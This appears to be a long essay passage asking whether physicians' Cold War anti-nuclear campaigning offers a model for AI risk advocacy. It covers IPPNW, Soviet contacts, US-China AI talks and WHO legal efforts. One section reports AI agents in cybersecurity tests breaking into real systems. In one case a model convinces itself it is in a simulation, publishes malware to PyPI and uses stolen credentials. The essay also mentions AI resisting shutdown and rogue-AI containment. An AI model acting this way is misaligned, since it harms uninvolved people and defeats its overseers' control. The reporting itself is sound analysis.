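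Doctors don't need to point out that medicine could not help if AI systems escaped human control and killed everyone, because no one believes otherwise. In 1962, by contrast, many Americans believed that shelters and hospitals would save them in a nuclear war, so they learned something new from the Boston calculations.

People disagree about whether AI systems will escape control at all. Bengio and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to settle whether and how present abilities would lead to that, and medical training does not help answer that question.

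Armitage avoids the problem by arguing from the size of the harm. Because advanced AI would threaten public health, Armitage writes, doctors have "substantial credibility in highlighting the dangers". But an asteroid would threaten public health too, and that doesn't give doctors credibility on orbits. The article also shows how easily a doctor can end up making claims outside medicine. It describes all the AI systems available in May 2025 as "narrow" and unable to transfer knowledge between fields. That was already a poor description of o3, which did so well on virology protocols and could also write software. Armitage adds that a superintelligence would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch. Serious researchers disagree about this, and medical training doesn't help in judging who is right.

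Doctors' expertise does apply to some AI scenarios. An AI system that was trying to kill people might release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and the casualties would be much the same as if a terrorist had done it. Doctors could describe the consequences of such an attack, but they couldn't say how likely an AI system is to attempt one.

Prevention may not be the only remedy for AI. The nearest equivalent of treatment would be to isolate the system or switch it off, and researchers have begun to study how. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is about response and resilience, and draws on RAND Corporation work on technical options for countering a rogue AI. All of these options might fail against a sufficiently capable system, but computer scientists and engineers would have to show that, as doctors once showed that hospitals could not cope with a nuclear bomb.

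### Hiroshima and the break-ins

Doctors writing about nuclear war had evidence from two bombed cities and many weapons tests, and the rough size of the arsenals was public. At the Cambridge congress, for example, the Soviet radiation specialist M. A. Ilyin told the audience that an American Ohio-class submarine carried 24 missiles with a combined force of 19.2 megatons.

The casualty estimates were very uncertain. The physicist Joseph Rotblat told the same meeting that, in a RAND computer simulation of a limited nuclear war, the death toll could vary more than fifty-fold with factors such as the weather, the height of the explosions and the amount of warning. This uncertainty did little to weaken the doctors' argument, which held even for a single bomb. People disagreed about whether anyone would launch the weapons, but not about whether they would explode if launched.

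AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. Until recently, the evidence on loss of control came almost entirely from laboratory tests and forecasts. In July 2026, two developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers while the developers were testing the agents' hacking skills.

OpenAI was the first to report an incident, on 21 July. Its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment and get into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Anthropic had given its model Claude a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional organisation's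 machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

The most troubling case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. During the exercise, it found a made-up company's instructions telling staff to install software that did not exist. Claude set out to publish a malicious program under that name on PyPI, a real public library from which programmers install software. It needed an email address to open an account, and to get one it tried to obtain a phone number, looking first for a free one and then for money to buy one. It then found a free email service that didn't require a phone number, and published the program. Over about an hour, 15 real computer systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details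 from that system to get into the company's database.

Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the program would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had false information about where it was. It withdrew this explanation on 9 September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When the evidence that the systems were real was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model shown the same computer output without the task history were much more likely to recognise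 a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task.

The company also reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It had found no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. In an imitation of the exercise that the company built later, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30%. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

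These incidents are good evidence that an AI agent can do real harm that nobody asked for and that its developer can fail to foresee it, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide their actions or worked with other copies. The models were running without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. One of them stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, although re-runs suggested that this was partly luck.

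Hiroshima showed what a nuclear catastrophe would look like. The College's 1982 bibliography lists press reports of false warnings of a Soviet attack and of 27 accidents with American nuclear bombs, and the break-ins are more like those events. They show that controls can fail, but people can still disagree about how much worse the next failure could be.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

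In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies predictions, put questions about AI disasters to a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting other events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would now mean over 800 million people. The panel answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe:

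| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI would account for most of the danger. The panel answered before either company disclosed its break-ins.

The MIT survey, which seems much more alarming, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or a comparable loss of something intangible, such as democratic norms. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. Under this definition, the survey's experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations take no new precautions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an event of roughly that size, with at least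 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, its median expert said 62%, its median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

Individual AI researchers and executives have given some of the highest estimates of the risk of the worst outcomes. Besides the estimates from Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei that made the news in September, Axios reported that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, gave no number, but he expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then "most people could die". Insiders may be more worried because they know more, or because people who already feared AI were more likely to work on it.

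A doctor who wants to quote an expert on AI risk can therefore find almost any number from well under 1% to 25%, depending on the date, the scenario and the definition. Medical knowledge would not narrow the range much. For example, the forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before 10% of the world's population had died, which is mostly a question about politics.

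### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

Researchers had been comparing AI with nuclear technology for years before doctors took up the subject. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison and the standard objections to it. Critics object that AI is software with uses throughout the economy rather than a weapon, that private companies develop it, that it changes quickly, and that inspectors would struggle to detect it. They also object that no event has produced the kind of agreement about AI's danger that followed Hiroshima. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, but points out that a bomb requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while anyone can cheaply copy an AI model once its developer has released it.

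Several of these objections do not affect doctors much. The difficulty of inspecting software is a serious problem for a treaty, but it does not change how many intensive-care beds a city has. Private control of the evidence is a bigger problem for doctors. Anyone with a suitable laboratory could measure strontium-90 in a tooth, but the two hacked organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the break-ins, which might never have come to light if the company had not searched its own records. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found the redactions justified on balance, but a medical association could not have checked that for itself.

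AI also changes faster than the facts about nuclear war did. The College could still cite the Boston articles after twenty years, because the effects of a hydrogen bomb had not changed. A doctor who repeated Anthropic's July account of the break-ins in a lecture would have had to correct it six weeks later. Even professional forecasters have trouble keeping up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened in April 2026, when the best models could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. Panelists had to predict the figure for the end of the year, but METR added a new model to the benchmark before the survey closed. An inquiry into AI that took eighteen months, as the British Medical Association's inquiry into nuclear war did, would probably report on models that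 hardly anyone still used.

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI may help doctors a great deal. Makrehchi notes that the models that help design drugs could also help make new pathogens. A doctor who wants to slow down AI in general therefore has to consider the patients who would get new treatments later, or too late. Doctors can at least help estimate the harm from such delays. That harm is much smaller for narrow measures, such as safeguards that stop a model from giving advice on making a pathogen, than for a halt to all development.

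The anti-nuclear doctors also contradicted official reassurance. Brody compared civil defence to a government that encourages people to smoke, eat fat and avoid exercise, then asks family doctors to run a campaign called "You Can Survive Coronary Disease", with four aspirins a day as the remedy. AI developers, however, issue alarming warnings themselves, so doctors who repeat them reveal nothing new. Doctors could still check a government's claim that its hospitals are ready for an engineered pandemic, but checking a company's claim that its tests would catch a dangerous model requires a different kind of expert.

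Finally, nuclear weapons threatened doctors' lives but not their jobs. Makrehchi lists law and accounting among the fields that AI is reshaping as it takes over routine mental work. A lawyer who calls for strict limits on AI may be right, but the public will wonder whether the limits are meant to protect the public or lawyers. People will have less reason to doubt the lawyer's motives if the proposed limits cover only a handful of the most dangerous models and not software that drafts contracts.

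### "Doctors were not weapons experts either"

The doctors of the 1960s had the same doubts about themselves. According to Lown's *Prescription for Survival*, one question facing the founders of Physicians for Social Responsibility was whether the nuclear threat lay outside their expertise. Two decades later, journalists were still asking after the group's symposia why doctors were talking about a political issue, as Helen Caldicott recalled in an interview quoted by Drollette (2018). Kellis, Hale and Hodgkin (2025) report that most physicians do not see reducing the threat of nuclear war as part of their professional duties.

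The anti-nuclear doctors relied on other experts for knowledge they lacked. The organisers in Cambridge described the medical and psychological consequences of nuclear weapons as "the realm of our expertise", and brought in Rotblat, a physicist, to explain what the weapons would do. Doctors could rely on computer scientists in the same way. But physicists broadly agreed about what a one-megaton explosion does to a city, while AI researchers disagree about whether and how people would lose control of AI, which is what doctors would need them to explain. A careful doctor could still say that specialists differ widely on how likely this is, and that doctors could not help if it happened. That statement would be accurate but not very rousing.

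Defenders of a medical campaign on AI can also point out that doctors never had to show that nuclear war was likely. They only had to show that it could happen and that nobody could treat the victims. The MIT researchers similarly say that most established frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable. This is a good reason to want the risk reduced without waiting for the experts to agree, but anyone can make the same argument without medical training. As Black said of disarmament, doctors may have views as citizens, but these "carry no special authority".

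Hatz defends the comparison more usefully, arguing that it can teach something even where the two technologies differ. For doctors, the Boston method carries over better than the slogan about prevention. They could already apply it to an engineered outbreak in a given city, because few people doubt that such an outbreak is possible. To apply it to loss of control over AI, they would first need a scenario that sceptical computer scientists accepted as a fair starting point, and nobody has yet produced one.

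## Did contacts between American and Soviet doctors change policy, and could they be repeated over AI?

By the late 1970s Bernard Lown thought Physicians for Social Responsibility had failed. The group had influenced public opinion, but the arms race was speeding up, and whenever Lown argued for restraint he was told, "You can't trust the Russians." In a telephone interview recorded by Spencer (1994) in *Lown, Bernard*, he said he hoped to answer this objection by having American and Soviet doctors work together, which could show that the two sides were able to cooperate and that Russians feared nuclear war too.

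### The Soviet leader's cardiologist

In July 1979 six people met at Lown's house near Boston to discuss what to do, according to *Prescription for Survival*. One of them was James Muller, a younger Harvard cardiologist, who says he had the idea of joining forces with Russian doctors. According to Harvard Magazine's *Free Speech, the Bomb—and Donald Trump*, Muller had learned Russian, worked in a Moscow hospital and translated a book on heart attacks by the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeny Chazov. Chazov, whom Lown knew well, was the personal doctor of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

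Chazov liked the idea but at first refused to take part, because he expected politics to take over the movement and ruin its doctors' careers. Lown changed his mind in March 1980. Later that year, four American and three Soviet doctors met in Geneva and agreed to set up International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Soviet troops had recently invaded Afghanistan, and many American doctors wanted no contact with Soviet colleagues, so the founders agreed to limit themselves to one issue. IPPNW says that 80 doctors from 12 countries attended its first congress, in Virginia.

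Chazov could get a hearing in Moscow that no foreign campaigner could. Lown describes a speech on nuclear war that Chazov prepared for the Communist Party's Central Committee, probably in 1982. The staff of Mikhail Suslov, the party's head of ideology, rejected and rewrote it. Chazov appealed to another senior figure, Konstantin Chernenko, and then gave his own version. The hall was silent until Brezhnev walked to the podium and said these were the first sensible words he had heard in a long time. Lown must have heard this story second-hand, so the details may be embellished.

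The group also reached the Soviet public. Early on a Saturday evening in June 1982, three American and three Soviet doctors spent an hour on Soviet television discussing the cost of the military and telling viewers that neither shelters nor the Red Army could protect them from nuclear war. Soviet officials constantly praised peace but discouraged open discussion of disarmament, partly because they feared it would weaken support for the armed forces. IPPNW says the programme was live and reached 100 million people, though Lown remembered taping it two days earlier and Muller remembered flying a copy to New York before it aired. All three major American networks declined to watch it.

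Outsiders came to see the doctors as a way to reach the Kremlin. In 1986 Donald Trump, then a property developer worried about nuclear war, asked IPPNW to help him meet the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Lown met with Trump in New York.

IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The Nobel committee praised it for "spreading authoritative information" and making people aware of what atomic warfare would do. This was praise for educating the public, not for influencing any government. The award also drew attacks, some of them because Chazov had signed a letter in 1973 against the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov.

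### Why Gorbachev stopped testing

IPPNW's most specific claim of influence concerns the Soviet Union's unilateral halt to nuclear tests in 1985. The group says that it called for a halt weeks before Moscow announced one, and that Lown and Chazov later helped persuade Gorbachev to extend it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1983 | Lown starts urging Soviet officials to take unilateral steps, beginning with a halt to tests |
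| January 1985 | Lown and Chazov endorse the idea at a press conference in Los Angeles |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| May 1985 | Officials in Moscow tell Lown that the halt will go ahead |
| Late July 1985 | Gorbachev announces a halt from 6 August to the end of the year |
| December 1985 | IPPNW receives the Nobel Prize; Lown and Chazov then urge Gorbachev to extend the halt |
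| April 1986 | Leaders of Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, make the same request to his foreign minister |
| July 1986 | American seismologists begin monitoring the main Soviet test site |
| February 1987 | The Soviet Union resumes testing |

The public appeal that IPPNW lists came too late to cause the decision, since Lown had already heard about the decision in May. His private lobbying is a more plausible cause. On repeated trips to Moscow, he argued that the Soviet Union should act first and let Western public opinion force Washington to respond. Alexander Bessmertnykh, a deputy foreign minister, objected that the Americans would do nothing, the newspapers would lose interest, and the West would call the Soviet Union a liar when it eventually tested again.

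Chazov also resisted until the press conference in the Los Angeles mayor's office. With reporters already coming into the room, he rejected two drafts of a joint statement, said "to hell with it" and signed the third. Lown thinks Chazov had no permission to sign. Officials in Moscow would have assumed that he did, because people in his position did not normally make Soviet foreign policy on their own.

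Several officials told Lown over vodka and caviar at a banquet that May that he had succeeded, but it is hard to know how much weight to give such compliments. Lown had made the same case in Moscow for well over a year without success, and the leadership accepted it only after Gorbachev took power, within about two months.

Gorbachev also didn't need a cardiologist to suggest a unilateral halt to nuclear tests, because there was a precedent. Nikita Khrushchev had unilaterally stopped Soviet tests in 1958, and the United States followed five months later. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, suggest that this may have inspired Gorbachev. They also think he saw the nuclear freeze campaign in the United States as a sign that opponents of the arms race were gaining support there. Doctors had contributed to that campaign, but so had many other people.

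Gorbachev also had advice from physicists. The most important was Evgeny Velikhov, a nuclear fusion specialist who had accompanied him to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Lown recalled that Velikhov and other Soviet scientists fully supported a halt to tests, so Gorbachev could hear the same advice from people he already consulted about weapons. Lown says he introduced Velikhov to the American physicist Frank von Hippel at IPPNW's 1983 congress in Amsterdam and told them to work together. Von Hippel's own account, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013), instead begins with a letter in which Velikhov's committee asked American scientists whether they still opposed missile defence. If Lown is right, the doctors deserve some indirect credit for what the physicists did.

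Ronald Reagan's military spending, which many Americans believe forced the Soviet Union to give way, doesn't explain the Soviet pause in testing well. Economic strain probably did make Gorbachev want a cheaper foreign policy, but a government struggling to match American weapons had good reason to keep testing its own. Reagan's officials said at the time that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and didn't need more for a while. That would explain a pause of five months, but less easily one of eighteen, during which the Americans kept testing.

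The main scholarly study of these questions is *Unarmed Forces* by Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, who used Russian archives and interviewed activists and policymakers on both sides. He concludes that international groups of scientists, doctors and other citizens at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. They supplied information and ideas to a closed society and encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. On this view, economic and military pressure could have pushed Moscow toward either moderation or a harder line, and outsiders helped Gorbachev's reformers argue for moderation. Evangelista also connects the groups' influence to the structure of the Soviet state. Few outsiders could reach the leadership, but a leader who agreed with them could act without first winning over a parliament.

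This is good evidence that unofficial contacts mattered, but it covers several groups working at once, so it doesn't isolate the doctors' effect. In a review of *Unarmed Forces*, Herbert Abrams (2001) attributes the halt "at least in part" to such groups. He was not a neutral reviewer, since he was one of the four Americans who had met Chazov in Geneva.

The doctors have a somewhat better claim to have influenced the first extension. The halt was about to expire, the United States had not joined it, and the doctors met Gorbachev in person just after collecting a Nobel Prize. According to the foreword to *Prescription for Survival*, Lown pressed him to continue the halt, and he did. IPPNW says only that its presidents "help[ed] persuade him", which seems fair. The meeting probably made it easier for Gorbachev to do what he already wanted to do. By the time of the later extensions, legislators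 and physicists were asking for the same thing.

### The 1987 missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all 2,611 American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. When Lown retired as IPPNW's president in 1993, Gorbachev sent him a copy of the treaty with a handwritten note saying that it would probably not have happened without Lown's help.

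A retirement tribute is weak evidence, and Lown himself could not confirm this one. When Spencer asked how Gorbachev came to change his position on these missiles, Lown said he didn't know whether there had been any foreign influence. He suggested asking people in Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons, who by then had better access to Gorbachev.

Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space, known as Star Wars, was the obstacle to an agreement. Gorbachev had refused to cut missiles unless the United States limited the plan, and Reagan refused to limit it. In February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's advisers, urged him in a memo to separate the two issues. Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, made the same case at a forum in Moscow, predicting that Star Wars would collapse because it was expensive and would not work. He had discussed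 this beforehand with two American scientists in a flat that the KGB had bugged, and the KGB sent Gorbachev parts of the transcript. Meanwhile the US Congress was restricting the programme to research, which made the programme look less threatening.

Lown was also in Moscow that month and spoke for the doctors when the forum's participants met Gorbachev in the Kremlin. But Gorbachev had to decide whether he could safely ignore Star Wars, and physicists and political advisers could help with that much more than doctors could.

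### Monitoring the test site

Reagan's officials said nobody could verify a halt to testing and hinted that the Soviet Union might be cheating with small explosions at its main site in Kazakhstan. The same problem had kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The Americans had wanted at least five or six inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than two or three.

Opponents of a test ban worried that a country could hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb during an earthquake. Seismologists had found a way to detect this, because the vibrations from a distant earthquake are mainly at low frequencies, while an explosion also produces higher ones. In 1979 an array of instruments in Norway recorded an earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. Only the earthquake was visible between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz it faded and a sharp spike appeared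 from an explosion of about half a kiloton in Kazakhstan, some 4,000 kilometres away. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev this recording in July 1986.

By then American instruments were also in Kazakhstan. Velikhov had suggested in October 1985 that a non-governmental body do the monitoring. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was free to. It raised $1 million from foundations and recruited university seismologists, who arrived on 9 July 1986 to set up the first of three stations around the site. Hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, objected to letting foreigners in, and Gorbachev suggested calling the project off. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied that the Americans were already there.

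Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) say in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* that this openness had a dramatic effect on the US House of Representatives. In August 1986 the House voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. All three writers took part in these exchanges and may overrate their effect, and supporters of a test ban in Congress were already pushing for one before any seismologist reached Kazakhstan. The project undercut the argument that nobody could check compliance, but it didn't persuade Reagan's officials, because they also wanted to test new warheads. Supporters needed six more years to win enough votes in the Senate. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, and a law passed the following month forced it to stop.

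Doctors had given Soviet reformers respectable foreign allies and a way to speak to the public about nuclear war. They could also get close to powerful people, since patients confide in their doctors. Lown treated Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, and tried out ideas on him. But doctors could only tell an American senator who distrusted the Russians that the Russian doctors seemed sincere, while the seismometers provided evidence that didn't depend on trust.

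### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which lead AI development, have already started talking about it. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that their governments had just held a first AI dialogue when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, even though Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. After the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. It would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI.

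According to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and noted that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

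So doctors have less to offer as go-betweens than they had in 1980. Xi and Trump can meet without their help, and Xi already says that people should stay in control of AI. The harder problem is checking that each country keeps its promises. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what a company is training inside it. Computer scientists and engineers would have to design an equivalent of the seismometers that could reveal whether a developer was breaking an agreed limit without giving away how its models work.

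Gorbachev's halt is also a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes one country will pause first. The Soviet Union stopped testing for eighteen months and the United States did not join, much as Bessmertnykh had predicted. Lown later admitted that the plan needed a peace movement strong enough to make Washington respond, and that no such movement existed. A country that stopped training its most powerful AI models for eighteen months would probably take a bigger risk, because AI changes much faster than nuclear warheads did.

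### The Rome declaration and IPPNW's new outreach

IPPNW has begun to campaign on AI, mostly as a new reason to worry about nuclear weapons. It says it was one of two initiators of a July 2026 assembly at the Pope's summer residence outside Rome, which brought together more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, diplomats, religious leaders and others. AI workers and industry representatives also attended, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed the resulting declaration on 16 July.

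The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), goes well beyond nuclear weapons. It calls for a "coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI, backed by verification and by tests inside and outside the companies. It says no organisation should start fully automated self-improvement of AI systems without the means to monitor and halt it. It also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, the demand that Clarke (2026) put first in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

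IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) presented the event more narrowly, as a call to abolish nuclear weapons, and left out the slowdown. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board, said that the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems could not be reversed and that "we must eliminate nuclear weapons". This may be right, but IPPNW has long proposed it, and it would do nothing about an engineered pandemic or loss of control. The declaration contains no medical argument. IPPNW contributed by helping to bring the participants together, which is what it did best in the 1980s, but this time its guests included no equivalent of Chazov, someone a head of government is known to listen to about AI.

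The group is also trying to rebuild its contacts with doctors in rival countries. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR, 2025) reports that American and Russian physicians at the group's 2025 congress in Nagasaki discussed extending New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. IPPNW's executive director, Michael Christ, wrote on the Peace and Health Blog in October 2026 that the group was reviving dialogue in Russia and China, and cited "a dangerous arms race in nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence". The October issue of IPPNW's *Vital Signs* (2026) features the group's outreach to China alongside an article headed "Don't let AI get the bomb". These early efforts have not yet produced any known change in either government's policy on AI.

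### What doctors could bring to both sides

Doctors and microbiologists could contribute most on engineered outbreaks, which could spread to both countries whoever started them. They could repeat the Boston exercise together for, say, Chicago and Shanghai, and neither government could then easily dismiss the result as the other's propaganda. They could also help make the new incident channel useful. If an unusual disease appeared in one country, its government might suspect an attack by the other. Doctors who already knew and trusted one another could compare cases and genetic sequences, and tell both governments what they agreed on. They would need to settle in advance which outbreaks to report and what information to share, because this would be hard to negotiate during an epidemic.

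The United States and China already have an unofficial channel for discussing health. In June 2026, American and Chinese experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Hangzhou for the eleventh round of this dialogue, summarised in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026). They discussed AI as a medical tool and agreed, for example, that the supervising clinician should remain legally responsible for AI-assisted care and that the two countries could develop methods of checking medical AI together. Participants could add AI-assisted pathogens to the agenda without creating a new organisation, but they would have to be willing to take on a much more sensitive subject.

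Participants could brief officials on the results, as happened after another unofficial dialogue. A delegation from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences briefed the State Department after discussing nuclear strategy with the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences in July 2025, according to the American Academy's *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026).

### How freely can they talk?

Lown and Chazov became friends through their work on heart disease, which raised no national security concerns. Biomedical research is now a source of suspicion between the United States and China. The Hangzhou participants said that the climate had worsened since they met a year earlier. Joint academic publications peaked at about 15,000 in 2020 and have since fallen. The United States has refused visas to Chinese scientists, and its National Institutes of Health have ended the foreign subawards that were the main source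 of funding for joint academic projects. Both countries also have biosecurity laws, and the participants thought the way officials apply them did more damage than their wording. Outbreak data would be among the hardest to share, because each government worries about what the other could do with it.

Chinese and American doctors still meet when the subject is politically safe. *Advancing China–U.S. Medical Exchange* (2026), published by Peking Union Medical College Hospital, reports that the hospital's president led delegations to Johns Hopkins, Yale, Stanford and other American institutions in the spring of 2026 to talk about medical education, rare diseases and healthy ageing.

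In China, the state is closely involved in work on peace and disarmament. IPPNW was proud that the Chinese government had approved its 2004 congress in Beijing. Pugwash's *Secretary General events in China, Russia, and US* describes meetings in China with the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament. A China Daily article calls this association the country's largest "non-governmental" peace organisation, but its president is also a vice chairman of the standing committee of China's national legislature.

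Contact can still be useful despite these ties. Chazov wasn't independent either, and a man from the Central Committee travelled with him to keep him to the party line. His closeness to power gave him influence in Moscow but also made many Americans distrust him. A Chinese doctor with no official connections could speak more freely in private but would have little influence on policy, while one with good connections might only repeat the government's position. Chazov was useful to Lown because he had the connections and, at least once, was willing to sign something Moscow had not approved. A Chinese counterpart would have to take a similar risk.

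## How did medical evidence enter international law, and could it do so for AI?

While Lown and Chazov were lobbying national leaders, the medical evidence was also reaching governments through the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. Member governments vote on the WHO's work in the World Health Assembly, so the agency is more cautious than a campaigning group. But once the Assembly has endorsed a conclusion, governments can't easily call it propaganda.

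### The WHO reports

In 1981 the World Health Assembly asked for a committee to study what the WHO could do to help prevent nuclear war. The committee included physicists, doctors, geneticists and burn specialists. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1983, it concluded that it was impossible to prepare health services to deal systematically with a nuclear war, and that nuclear weapons were the greatest immediate threat to human health and welfare. The Assembly endorsed these conclusions in 1983 and recommended that the WHO keep studying the subject.

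A group of six, including a Soviet geneticist, an American doctor and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, revised the report four years later. By then scientists had studied how smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and damage harvests, harming people even in countries that took no part in a nuclear war. In the WHO's *Effects of Nuclear War on Health and Health Services* (1987), the group estimated that using 1% of the world's nuclear arsenals on cities could kill more people in a few hours than died in the Second World War. The group repeated the argument about medical consequences but said it was "not for the committee to outline the political steps" towards prevention. This probably made it easier for governments that disagreed about disarmament to accept the report.

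Apart from the timing, there is little evidence for the claim in IPPNW's *Re-engaging WHO in nuclear weapons and health* (2024) that these reports were an important stimulus to disarmament and to the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev's decision to stop insisting on limits to Star Wars better explains the 1987 missile treaty. The reports' effect on international law is easier to trace. The WHO cited the 1987 edition when it put a question about nuclear weapons to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, as the court's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records.

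### Getting the question to the Court

The idea of going to the Court came from Harold Evans, a retired New Zealand judge, who wrote to the prime ministers of New Zealand and Australia about it in 1987. Evans wanted an advisory opinion, which is the Court's non-binding answer to a legal question asked by a UN body. Campaigners cannot request one, so they had to persuade governments to seek it through a UN body.

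IPPNW, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms and the International Peace Bureau launched the World Court Project to do this. IPPNW's *30 Years Later* (2026) reports that the doctors lobbied the WHO while the lawyers lobbied the UN General Assembly. In May 1993 the WHO's Assembly voted to ask whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would be breaking international law. In December 1994 the General Assembly voted, by 78 to 43 with 38 abstentions, to ask more broadly whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

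More than 500 organisations helped. In Britain, retired history teacher George Farebrother set out to collect millions of signed "Declarations of Public Conscience". These had a legal purpose. Under the Martens clause, a principle dating from 1899, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies.

The Court held hearings in late 1995. Twenty-two states spoke, and 13 of them argued that using nuclear weapons was illegal. The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki described what the bombs had done to their cities, and the Japanese government distanced itself from their testimony. Lijon Eknilang, who had lived through American testing in the Marshall Islands, told the judges about her seven miscarriages. Germany's representative argued that nuclear deterrence had preserved "peace and freedom", and that the question was political.

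### Why the Court turned the WHO away

The Court ruled on both requests on 8 July 1996, declining by 11 votes to 3 to answer the WHO's. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) sets out the reasoning that a specialised agency can ask for an opinion only if it is authorised to do so, the question is a legal one, and the question falls within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO met the first two conditions but not the third.

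An international organisation has only the powers that states have given it, which the Court called the "principle of speciality". The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and try to prevent those effects, but it would have to treat the injured the same way whether or not the attack was legal. The legality of the weapons was therefore outside its powers, and disarmament was the responsibility of other parts of the UN.

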